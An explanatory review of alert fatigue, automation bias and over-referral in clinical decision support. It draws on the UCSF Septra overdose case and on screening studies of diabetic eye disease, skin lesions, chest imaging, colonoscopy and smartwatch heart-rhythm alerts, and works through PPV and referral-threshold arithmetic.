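# Alert fatigue, over-referral and automation bias in clinical decision support and AI-assisted screening

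## Warnings, screening flags and the errors people make with them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings, predictions or advice at the time of a decision. Some of it warns a doctor about an order she is typing, and some of it marks scans that may show disease. Whether it helps a patient depends on how people respond. Doctors and nurses who get too many warnings begin to dismiss the ones that matter, which is called alert fatigue. Screening tools can send many healthy people for further tests, which is called over-referral when the extra cases found do not justify it. Automation bias is the habit of giving automated output more weight than it deserves.

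A 2013 medication error at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) involved both dismissed warnings and misplaced trust. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was admitted for a routine colonoscopy, and that evening he swallowed 38½ pills of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. This account, given in The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), comes from Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF physician who interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. He has told the story many times, and the retellings differ in small ways. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, gives the boy's age as 12.

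According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one pill. She typed 160, but the unit field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), so the system multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight. The figures are consistent, since 160 mg/kg for a boy of 38.5 kg is 6,160 mg, or 38½ pills of 160 mg. Most accounts round this to 39 pills and a 39-fold overdose. They disagree about why the field was set to mg/kg. Salber writes that the system kept whichever unit the prescriber had last used, while EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, describes mg/kg as the default for children under 40 kg. The boy's weight is compatible with both explanations.

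An alert appeared when the physician signed the order, but she clicked out of it, taking it for "yet another annoying one with no clinical significance", as Wachter put it in a remark quoted by EyeWorld. The pharmacist dismissed an alert too. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes a pharmacist who shared a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues while alerts came up on every other medication. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, he counts 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, presumably for all the hospital's physicians together, since for one doctor that would be a thousand or more a day. Seegert adds that the system could not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so the warning about a massive overdose appeared among warnings about minor problems.

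At UCSF a robot filled the order. Wachter thinks that in the past a pharmacy technician pouring out the pills would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on. The nurse who received the pills was covering a ward she did not know, and EyeWorld adds that she had only ever given this antibiotic as a liquid or into a vein. She found the number odd. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Then she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner confirmed a dose of 39. A barcode scanner at this stage checks the drug against the order, but not whether the order is right for the patient. She took the match as a sign that the dose was right, and gave it.

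The boy first felt anxious, mildly confused and numb all over. Later he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

This is a single event, which Wachter reconstructed from interviews after the outcome was known, so it can't show how often such errors happen. The nurse also had reasons to go ahead that had little to do with the scanner. She was afraid of looking foolish, and in Salber's account the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. Still, the staff made two different errors with the technology. The physician and the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning, and the nurse dropped her own correct doubt when the scan matched the order. (Seegert writes that the nurse ignored alerts as well, but in Wachter's own account she received none.) Despite the case, Wachter says in PSNet's *New Insights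 Safety and Health IT* that he would avoid a hospital without electronic records, computerised ordering or barcoding.

### Kinds of decision support

The simplest decision support follows written rules. Each rule specifies a condition, such as a drug that the patient's allergy list rules out or a dose above a set limit, and the software shows a warning whenever an order meets it. Many of these warnings are interruptive alerts, which the prescriber must answer or dismiss before continuing. Dismissing an alert without following its recommendation is called overriding it. For the most dangerous orders, some hospitals use a hard stop, which blocks the order.

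Rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only what their writers included. Eye surgeons told EyeWorld that they get heart rate and blood pressure warnings when they prescribe eye drops, because the drops contain the same compounds as medicines that act on the whole body. For children, the ordering system also calculates the dose from the child's weight, which spares the doctor some arithmetic but gives her less reason to check the result. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), a teaching case from the year of the UCSF overdose, listed complacency among the risks of computerised ordering.

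A predictive model combines many items in a patient's record to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The hospital chooses how high the probability must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients who have the condition but also produces more warnings about patients who don't.

Image readers are programs trained on large collections of scans. They score an image or mark a suspicious-looking region with what is called a flag. Some assist a radiologist, and some highlight possible polyps while a doctor performs a colonoscopy. Others work without a specialist at the first step. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software checked images for eye disease and no specialist re-read them at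 the point of care.

Large language models, which generate text in response to text prompts, are the newest addition. A physician can describe a case in ordinary words and get a list of possible diagnoses, or a hospital can use a model to read the notes and comment on the planned treatment. Unlike rule-based systems, these models can respond to questions that nobody anticipated when building them.

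Sánchez distinguishes all such systems from older instruments. A laboratory analyser supplies a number for the clinician to interpret, whereas decision support supplies the interpretation, which directly enters the clinician's own thinking. A model's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how well a clinician will perform with it, so researchers have to test the two together.

### Alerts about known patients and flags in screening

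An alert during treatment concerns someone who is already a patient. The clinician has the chart, often has the patient in the next room, and can usually find out within minutes whether the alert is warranted. If it isn't, it has taken a little time and interrupted the clinician's thinking.

Screening is for people who feel well, and most of them are healthy. A flag may be the only reason to suspect a problem, and checking it means sending the person for further tests, which is called recall or referral. For a healthy person, a false flag leads to a second visit, some worry and perhaps a biopsy.

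Three measures describe how well a test separates the sick from the well. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 participants, radiologists read one group's mammograms with AI support. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, and that another 1.55 per 1,000 had interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Specificity was 98.5%. Applied to 10,000 women, with rounding, those rates give the following counts.

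| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Not recalled | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 64 out of 80, or 80%. Specificity is 9,771 out of 9,920, so the screen cleared about 98.5% of women without cancer. The PPV is still only 64 out of 213, about 30%, which means about seven in ten recalled women had no cancer. PPV depends on both the test and how common the disease is among the people tested. The counts describe radiologists working with software, because the radiologists decided whom to recall. The "cancer" column can include only cancers that were eventually diagnosed.

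Over-referral means referring more people without the disease than the benefit of the extra cases justifies. Whether recalling 149 healthy women for 64 cancers is too many depends partly on values, so it cannot be decided from the table. It also requires a comparison, which in MASAI was standard reading by two radiologists. Standard reading had the same specificity and a sensitivity of 73.8%, so finding the additional cancers did not raise the rate of false recalls.

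### Where the ideas came from

The idea of alert fatigue grew out of research on alarms, especially in intensive care. Wachter told WHYY that the monitors in his hospital's intensive care units produced 2.5 million alerts a month. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 scoping review, tried to produce one agreed definition but found this difficult because many publications described the term only roughly or did not define it at all. The descriptions overlap in portraying staff who hear too many alarms, many of them false, and become desensitised. These staff respond late or inadequately, and some switch the alarms off.

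Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, made a similar complaint about alerts in medical records and distinguished two mechanisms. One is cognitive overload, in which the clinician has too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort from the informative ones. The other is desensitisation, in which she stops responding to an alert because she has seen it so often. Clearing out useless alerts or lightening the workload should relieve overload, but desensitisation to a particular alert would ease only if that alert appeared less often.

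Alert fatigue here means a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or irrelevant ones. The word "appropriate" is needed because many overrides are correct. Dr Rao, an eye surgeon, told EyeWorld about dismissing a familiar kind of alert five to ten times a day. Rao worried about someday dismissing, just as quickly, a valid warning that a patient is allergic to the type of antibiotic Rao gives after almost every cataract operation. This had not happened yet. A count of overrides would show that Rao dismissed nearly every alert, but not whether any dismissal was a mistake.

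The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when pilots have computers that monitor the aircraft and recommend actions. For *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the researchers, both happen when people use the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", reading the computer's message without checking the other instruments.

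Skitka, Mosier and a NASA colleague, Mark Burdick, then ran an experiment with 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid and half had only the instruments. On the events where the aid failed, the students who had it did much worse than those without, as Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported. *Automation*, a report on Skitka's research, compares performance on exactly the same events with and without the aid, so the omission errors can be traced to having the aid rather than to a general tendency to complacency in long monitoring tasks. The report also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly. Whether the aid helped overall in practice would depend on how often it failed and how serious each failure was.

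### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse". False alarms commonly cause disuse. The same person can show both habits, because a warning system is silent most of the time and people can respond quite differently to its silence than to its warnings. Acting when the system warns is called compliance, and relaxing when it is silent is called reliance.

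False warnings reduce compliance. Misses should reduce reliance, but they are much harder to notice. A doctor often recognises a pointless alert on the spot, but she may not hear about a missed cancer until a year later, or at all if the patient goes elsewhere.

Suppose software alone had produced the flags in the table above. A radiologist would find that seven flags in ten were false, and that the software was right about 99.8% of the women it did not flag. Experience would teach her to doubt the flags and to trust the software when it flagged nothing, and neither response would be irrational. But a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 9,920 of the 10,000 women, or 99.2%, and would find no cancer. When a disease is rare, a long run of correct negative results is poor evidence that a system can detect it.

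Low compliance leads people to dismiss correct warnings, as the physician and the pharmacist did at UCSF. High reliance leads to omission errors, which Alberdi (2009) examined among people who use alerting tools, starting from a case in computer-assisted cancer detection. The nurse's mistake also came partly from high reliance. She told Wachter she knew that an order had to go through a doctor and a pharmacist to reach her. She took its arrival to mean that the earlier checks had found nothing wrong, but two alerts had gone off and the physician and the pharmacist had dismissed them.

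Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, one participant said that the record system gave no effective alerts, so staff did not rely on them and felt no fatigue. People who don't trust a system at all may check everything themselves. A system is probably riskier when it is good enough that people rely on its silence but gives so many false alerts that they ignore its warnings. Adjusting the threshold does not easily solve this problem. A higher threshold reduces false alerts and may restore some compliance, but the system then misses more cases, and clinicians who have come to rely on it are least likely to check when it is silent.

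## Over-referral: how screening tools flag many healthy people

About seven in ten women recalled in the Swedish mammography trial had no cancer, despite a specificity of 98.5%. Many screening tools have a lower specificity. When a disease is rare, even a low error rate among healthy people can produce more false positives than there are cases.

### The arithmetic of rare disease

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of the screened people who have the disease. Correct flags make up a share of everyone screened equal to prevalence × sensitivity. False flags make up a share equal to (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the PPV:

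PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

In a group of 10,000 people with the same prevalence as in the mammography example (0.8%), a tool with the same sensitivity (80%) flags 64 of the 80 people who have the disease. The number of the 9,920 healthy people it flags depends only on its specificity.

| Specificity | Diseased people flagged | Healthy people flagged | PPV |
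|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 64 | 149 | 30% |
| 95% | 64 | 496 | 11% |
| 90% | 64 | 992 | 6% |

A drop in specificity from 98.5% to 90% multiplies the false flags almost sevenfold. Better sensitivity hardly raises the PPV. A tool with 95% specificity that caught all 80 cases would still produce 496 false flags, so its PPV would be only 14%.

Many programs run several checks on each person. If a program looks for ten unrelated findings, each with a specificity of 95%, a healthy person has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing all ten, so about 40% of healthy people get at least one flag. To keep that share at 5%, each check would need a specificity of about 99.5%. Real checks are rarely independent, since a blurred image or an old scar can set off several at once, and the false flags then fall on fewer people. The same calculation applies to one test repeated over ten rounds of screening,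 but those results are rarely independent either, because whatever causes a false flag one year will often cause another the next.

### When a referral is worth making

A screening policy can flag many healthy people (false positives) without over-referring. Judging whether it refers too many people requires deciding how bad a needless referral is compared with a missed case.

The standard way to do this goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should test for it or treat it. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, a study of decisions in primary care, extends their model to referral. Let B be the net benefit of referring a person who has the disease, meaning how much better off she is than if nobody had referred her. Let H be the net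 harm of referring a healthy person. For someone whose probability of disease is p, referral brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the referral threshold:

p* = H ÷ (H + B)

On average, referral does more good than harm only above the threshold p*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the equivalent formula p* = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H).

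The formula can also be used to infer a person's values from the threshold they choose. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices* uses the example of a 10% threshold for referral to a cancer specialist, which means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. Patients differ in these values, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease.

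Decision curve analysis, a method from 2006, uses the threshold to score a whole tool. It subtracts the false positives, weighted by p* ÷ (1 − p*), from the true positives. With a threshold of 10% the weight is one ninth, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. In the table above, the tool with 98.5% specificity scores 64 − 17 = 47 per 10,000 people. At 95% specificity the score falls to 9, and at 90% it is −46, which is worse than screening nobody. With a threshold of 5% the weight is one nineteenth, and even the tool with 90% specificity is slightly worthwhile, with a score of 12. People with these two thresholds could therefore accept every count in the table and still disagree about whether the tool over-refers. For this reason, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) proposes labelling the threshold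 axis of such charts "preference".

A program's overall PPV can hide over-referral. A program with a PPV of 30% may be flagging some people whose risk is 60% and others whose risk is 2%. If p* is 10%, the referrals at 2% do more harm than good, even though the overall PPV is above the threshold. B and H also depend on what happens after the flag. If the treatment does little, or the disease would never have harmed the patient, B is smaller and the threshold should be higher. The threshold should also be higher when the queue is long, because a needless referral then delays someone who needs the appointment.

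The false-positive rate also depends on which step counts as a positive. *Baseline results from the Norwegian radiology-led lung cancer screening pilot* describes 1,005 people at high risk who had a CT scan (a detailed X-ray scan in slices). Radiologists sent 28 of them to a lung specialist, and 22 of the 28 had cancer, a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Counting every indeterminate or suspicious nodule (a small spot in the lung) as a positive raises the rate to 11.4%. Most people with these nodules had a repeat scan after three or six months instead of seeing a specialist. Adding this cheaper step between the flag and the referral lowers H.

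### Why tools flag too readily

Developers of screening software commonly set the threshold for flagging a patient by starting from a minimum sensitivity. *Beyond the Model*, which compares ways of setting the threshold in eye screening, notes that a high sensitivity requirement leads to hundreds or thousands of unnecessary referrals in a mass campaign. Developers start from sensitivity because a patient whose disease the software missed may go blind or die, and people will ask why. A needless referral is a small burden for each person, and it falls on patients and hospitals that had no part in choosing the threshold. Screening clinics are in a similar position to developers, because another department has to see the people they refer.

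Several developers and evaluators openly describe the preference for sensitivity. EyeArt, a program that grades diabetic eye disease, tends to overestimate its severity, and *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* attributes this to a "safety-oriented design". DAIRET, another eye program, has the opposite setting, and in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* it detected only 59.5% of patients who had any diabetic eye disease. The argument for accepting this is that mild disease does not immediately threaten sight and annual screening should catch any progression. This holds only if patients return every year, and the study did not measure what happened to them.

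A threshold as low as 5% is right if missing a case is nineteen times as bad as a needless referral. But setting the threshold to meet a sensitivity target skips estimating H and B, and clinics with very different queues then get the same default.

### Why results shift in a new population

A tool's PPV in a published test is often a poor guide to its PPV in use, because researchers tend to test on groups in which the disease is common. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, all 940 patients had been sent for a CT scan as well as a chest X-ray, and 9.7% had a nodule or mass visible on the X-ray. People who come for routine screening are far healthier. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a PPV of 64% when one person in ten has the disease, but 11% at the 0.8% prevalence in the table.

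In principle sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence, but in practice they also change when a tool moves from a test set to wider use. Patients in a test set often have more severe disease, which is easier to detect, and the recordings are cleaner. The review *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a neural network that looked for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) in Apple Watch data. Among patients undergoing cardioversion, a hospital procedure to restore normal rhythm, it had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90.2%. Among outpatients who reported having the condition, the figures were 67.7% and 67.6%. If 2% of watch wearers had atrial fibrillation, the positive predictive value would be 17% using the hospital figures and 4% using the outpatient figures.

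### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. Treating this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can prevent much of the blindness it causes. Screeners photograph the back of the eye and refer people whose photographs show disease. Software has graded these photographs in routine care for years, so this field has more evidence from practice than most.

Google's trial in Thailand, which began in 2018, showed early on that patients can be referred for reasons that have little to do with disease. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and nurses who sent photographs to a specialist could wait ten weeks for an answer. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that used Google's software instead (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).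 The software was designed to reject photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their images (MIT Technology Review, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the eye was healthy. The team then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed these images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

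Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the same programme. When the software diagnosed sight-threatening disease, it was right 79.2% of the time. This positive predictive value (PPV) was slightly higher than that of the retina specialists who re-read the images. But the programme referred 31.5% of all patients, because poor images and weak eyesight were also grounds for referral. The PPV therefore doesn't measure how many of the referred patients had sight-threatening disease.

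Google's software has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's grades for 4,537 randomly sampled photographs with those of American ophthalmologists. Several of the researchers work for Google or its sister company Verily. Among photographs clear enough to grade, 3.7% showed severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stages. For these stages, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0%, a specificity of 96.4% and a PPV of 50.7%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. It understated a few severe cases but graded them all as moderate, which is still enough for referral. Some of the people falsely flagged as having severe disease may have had moderate disease and needed referral anyway.

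A patient also needed referral if the software could not grade the image of either eye, and it rejected 20.9% of the photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. About 36% of the photographs met a criterion for referral on the software's grades, either because they were rejected or because they showed moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 25% on the ophthalmologists' grades. These figures leave out swelling at the centre of the retina. Rejected images account for three quarters of the gap, so in this sample better photographs or a more tolerant quality filter could remove more unnecessary referrals than a better disease grader. The sample included only images on which three ophthalmologists had reached agreement, so it probably left out some of the hardest ones. Brant and colleagues say that clinics could adjust both settings, but that the best trade-off for each institution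 has yet to be found.

A quality filter can also accept too many poor images. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested the program RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices, where staff photographed 183 patients who later had a full examination by an eye specialist. The program rejected none of the images, while human quality controllers judged 18.6% ungradable. It flagged 45 of 336 images, 14 of which showed retinopathy (a PPV of 31.1%), and missed 5 of the 19 images from affected eyes. Excluding the poor images raised sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0% but did not raise the PPV. All these figures are rough because there were only 19 affected eyes.

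Whether a PPV of 31% amounts to over-referral in Denmark depends on the alternative. Danish patients with type 2 diabetes already go to an eye specialist for screening, so a program that flags 13% of images would spare most of them the trip. The stronger objection there is that the program screens only for retinopathy, while the specialists also noted other eye findings, such as signs of glaucoma and cataract, in 96 of the 183 patients.

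Some apparent false positives are correct referrals that a human reviewer wrongly rejected. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a programme in which general practitioners had the final say over referrals proposed by software called NaIA-RD and rejected many of them. An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier decisions re-read 328 of the rejected cases, all of which the practitioners had graded as mild disease, and judged 93% of them referable. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so this percentage does not apply to all the rejected referrals. Even so, the software's measured false-positive rate partly reflected the practitioners' errors.

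### Skin lesions

British general practitioners refer patients with a suspicious mole or sore to urgent skin cancer clinics, and most of these lesions are benign. Two older studies cited in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy and Challenges of the Two-Week Wait Referral Pathway* reported specificities of 19.5% and 34.5% for such referrals, without any AI. Hospitals have introduced software after this step to send some patients home. A false positive from the software keeps the general practitioner's referral in place rather than creating a new one.

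Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that the program DERM assessed at a hospital trust in north-west England. Of these, 274 (22.3%) never needed an in-person appointment with a dermatologist. Among the biopsied lesions, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3%, a specificity of 21% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 46.5%. The dermatologists who saw the same lesions had a lower sensitivity (88.5%) but a higher specificity (61%) and PPV (62.1%).

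The 21% specificity covers only lesions that a dermatologist had found worrying enough to cut out. It leaves out the many benign lesions that DERM or a dermatologist cleared without a biopsy, so DERM's specificity across all referrals must be higher, though we can't tell from the study by how much. The meta-analysis *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?* reports a pooled specificity of 82% and a sensitivity of 89% across published tests of such tools. The gap between 82% and 21% is mostly due to which lesions the researchers counted.

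A dermatologist reviewed every discharge that DERM proposed, and four lesions that the software had classed as benign turned out to be cancers. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can. The review therefore used specialist time to catch a small number of cancers, which is the trade-off that p* describes. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the review may be premature. DERM's developers can adjust its threshold for each hospital, but raising it would discharge more patients with cancer as well as more with benign lesions.

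Phone apps bring the same technology to people whom no doctor has examined. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* summarises nine studies of six apps on just over 700 lesions. Accuracy varied widely, many photographs were unusable, and some studies found that apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk. False alarms would be a larger problem for an app than for a hospital tool because app users are healthier than hospital patients. If 1% of the moles that people photographed were malignant, a tool with the pooled 89% sensitivity and 82% specificity would flag about twenty moles for every one that was malignant. An app with the error rates in that review could send many healthy people to the doctor and wrongly reassure some who have melanoma.

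### Chest imaging and lung nodules

Chest X-ray software often looks for several abnormalities at once, so the multiple-check problem applies directly. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on the LungIMPACT trial, which studied 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five English hospital trusts. Most of the patients had symptoms, so this was not strictly screening, but only 0.6% of the X-rays led to a lung cancer diagnosis. The software reported on nine categories of finding. Its results differed from the radiologist's report on 30.3% of X-rays, and expert radiologists reviewed 26,505 of these discrepancies.

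The experts found nothing to act on in 21,511 of the X-rays they reviewed, about four in five. For nodules, they rejected 5,783 of the software's flags and confirmed 1,306. Across all nine categories they rejected 28,133 flags, more than one per X-ray reviewed. These counts give a sense of the work involved in settling disagreements, but not the software's overall PPV, because the review left out the X-rays on which the software and radiologist had agreed.

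Radiologists passed over some useful flags. Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist called normal and the software called abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both called the X-ray abnormal. But of the 21,511 X-rays in which the experts saw nothing to act on, 57 (0.3%) were from people later diagnosed with cancer, a lower rate than in the whole trial. Sending all of those people for CT would have meant hundreds of scans for each cancer.

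The contrast with human readers is sharper in people without symptoms. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compares three programs with doctors on X-rays from health check-ups. The programs made 0.065 to 0.147 false detections per examination, compared with 0.002 for the doctors who read first. That is 650 to 1,470 false detections per 10,000 examinations, compared with 20. All three programs found more of the suspected cancers than the doctors did. A second reader could reject most of the false detections before any patient was called back, so the extra burden might fall more on reading time than on referrals.

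CT scans show far smaller nodules than X-rays do, and most small nodules are harmless. When a Chinese hospital introduced detection software, the share of patients with at least one reported nodule rose from 32.4% to 65.2%, according to *Integrated Implementation Strategies to Promote the Use of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Software*. The two figures come from different periods, so other changes may have contributed. Of the 896 patients with nodules, only 25 agreed to a referral to a larger hospital, and 22 went. The increase in findings therefore led to few visits there, but the other patients now knew they had a nodule, and some would presumably need another scan.

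*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of CT studies, also finds that radiologists detect more nodules with AI. Four of the five studies that counted false positives per scan recorded more with AI, but the data were too incomplete to estimate the increase. According to the meta-analysis, finding more nodules of 5 mm or less has uncertain value because screening programmes do not routinely report nodules that small.

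The definition of a positive scan can change the result as much as the software does. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, a program correctly cleared 489 of 990 scans, which could have halved the radiologists' reading. But it missed or understated 29 scans that the radiologists had called intermediate or positive. When the researchers applied the newer 2025 European criteria, all 29 became negative. None of the cancers treated by then was in those 29 scans.

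### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

When a tool wrongly flags something during a colonoscopy, the doctor looks again and may remove a harmless growth. The flag does not lead to a referral because the patient is already having the procedure. Removing a growth carries some risk, a laboratory has to examine the tissue, and the patient may have to come back sooner for another colonoscopy.

Detection software helps doctors find more adenomas, the benign growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, summarised in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors using the software also remove about 11 to 39% more polyps that have no potential to become cancer.

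Many of the extra adenomas are tiny. In the trial reported in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, run at centres that already found many adenomas, the software increased the number per patient, mainly by adding very small ones. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was similar in both groups. These small adenomas are true positives in the statistics, yet removing one that would never have become cancer brings the patient no benefit. Doctors who find more adenomas do have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, but that association comes from differences between doctors, and no randomised trial has shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths. Estimates of B for the extra findings are therefore guesses. (Whether doctors lose skill by relying on the software is a separate question.)

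One remedy would be a second program that identifies polyps the doctor can leave in place. The *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* concludes that such programs can help characterise polyps but are not yet ready to be used for deciding whether to remove them.

### Heart-rhythm alerts from watches

A smartwatch can screen its owner continuously without a doctor's request. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that in the Apple Heart Study, watches checked the pulse of 419,297 people without known atrial fibrillation for a median of 117 days. Of these, 2,161 people (0.52%) received a notification of an irregular pulse. Even if every notification was a false alarm, the specificity over that period was about 99.5%.

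Participants who received a notification got an electrocardiogram (ECG) patch in the post, to wear for up to a week. Among the 450 people who returned a patch with usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation on the recording. When the watch gave a notification while a patch was recording, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. Only about a fifth of those notified returned a usable patch, and they may differ from the rest. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a normal week on the patch does not prove that the earlier notification was false. But a doctor who sees the patient weeks later will often find nothing, and has to decide whether to keep looking.

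Even a very specific test creates a lot of follow-up work when enough people use it. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* puts the number of watches with pulse sensors at about half a billion. At the rate in the Apple study, 2.6 million of their owners would get a notification within four months. Recording an ECG for a week for each of them would produce 18 million days of data, less than the 31 million in the article's title. Nobody knows how sensitive the watches are in different populations, so it is hard to say what this follow-up would achieve. Participants in the Apple study were 41 years old on average, and many were probably at low risk of stroke. Those people would benefit little even from a correct notification. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* warns of unnecessary referrals and of patients starting blood thinners too early.

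### Queues, and the case for more referrals

A low referral threshold is easier to defend where people would otherwise get no examination. Many of the people screened by the Indian programme live in areas without an ophthalmologist. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, and half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years. Some people lose a day's pay for an unnecessary trip to the eye hospital, but B is so large here that p* could be a few per cent.

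Screening on the spot can also get more people examined. In the ACCESS trial of young people with diabetes, which *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* summarises, everyone in the group given a software examination during a diabetes visit completed it. In the comparison group, which received a conventional referral and some education, 22% completed an eye examination. Because the usual practice in that trial was to refer everyone, software with imperfect specificity could find more disease while making fewer referrals. In a trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of people attended their referral when they got the software's result immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

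Many people still do not attend follow-up appointments. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that, in one American study, 35.5% of patients had follow-up within three months of AI-assisted screening, compared with 12% without it. A fair estimate of B has to allow for missed appointments, because a referral brings no benefit if the patient does not attend.

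Flagging abnormal X-rays does not necessarily get patients to follow-up tests sooner. The LungIMPACT trial tested whether using AI to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the reading queue would speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. Radiologists reported sooner, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without the reordering. English guidance calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and the national median wait for a chest CT in April 2025 was 15 days. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the earlier reports. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without AI.

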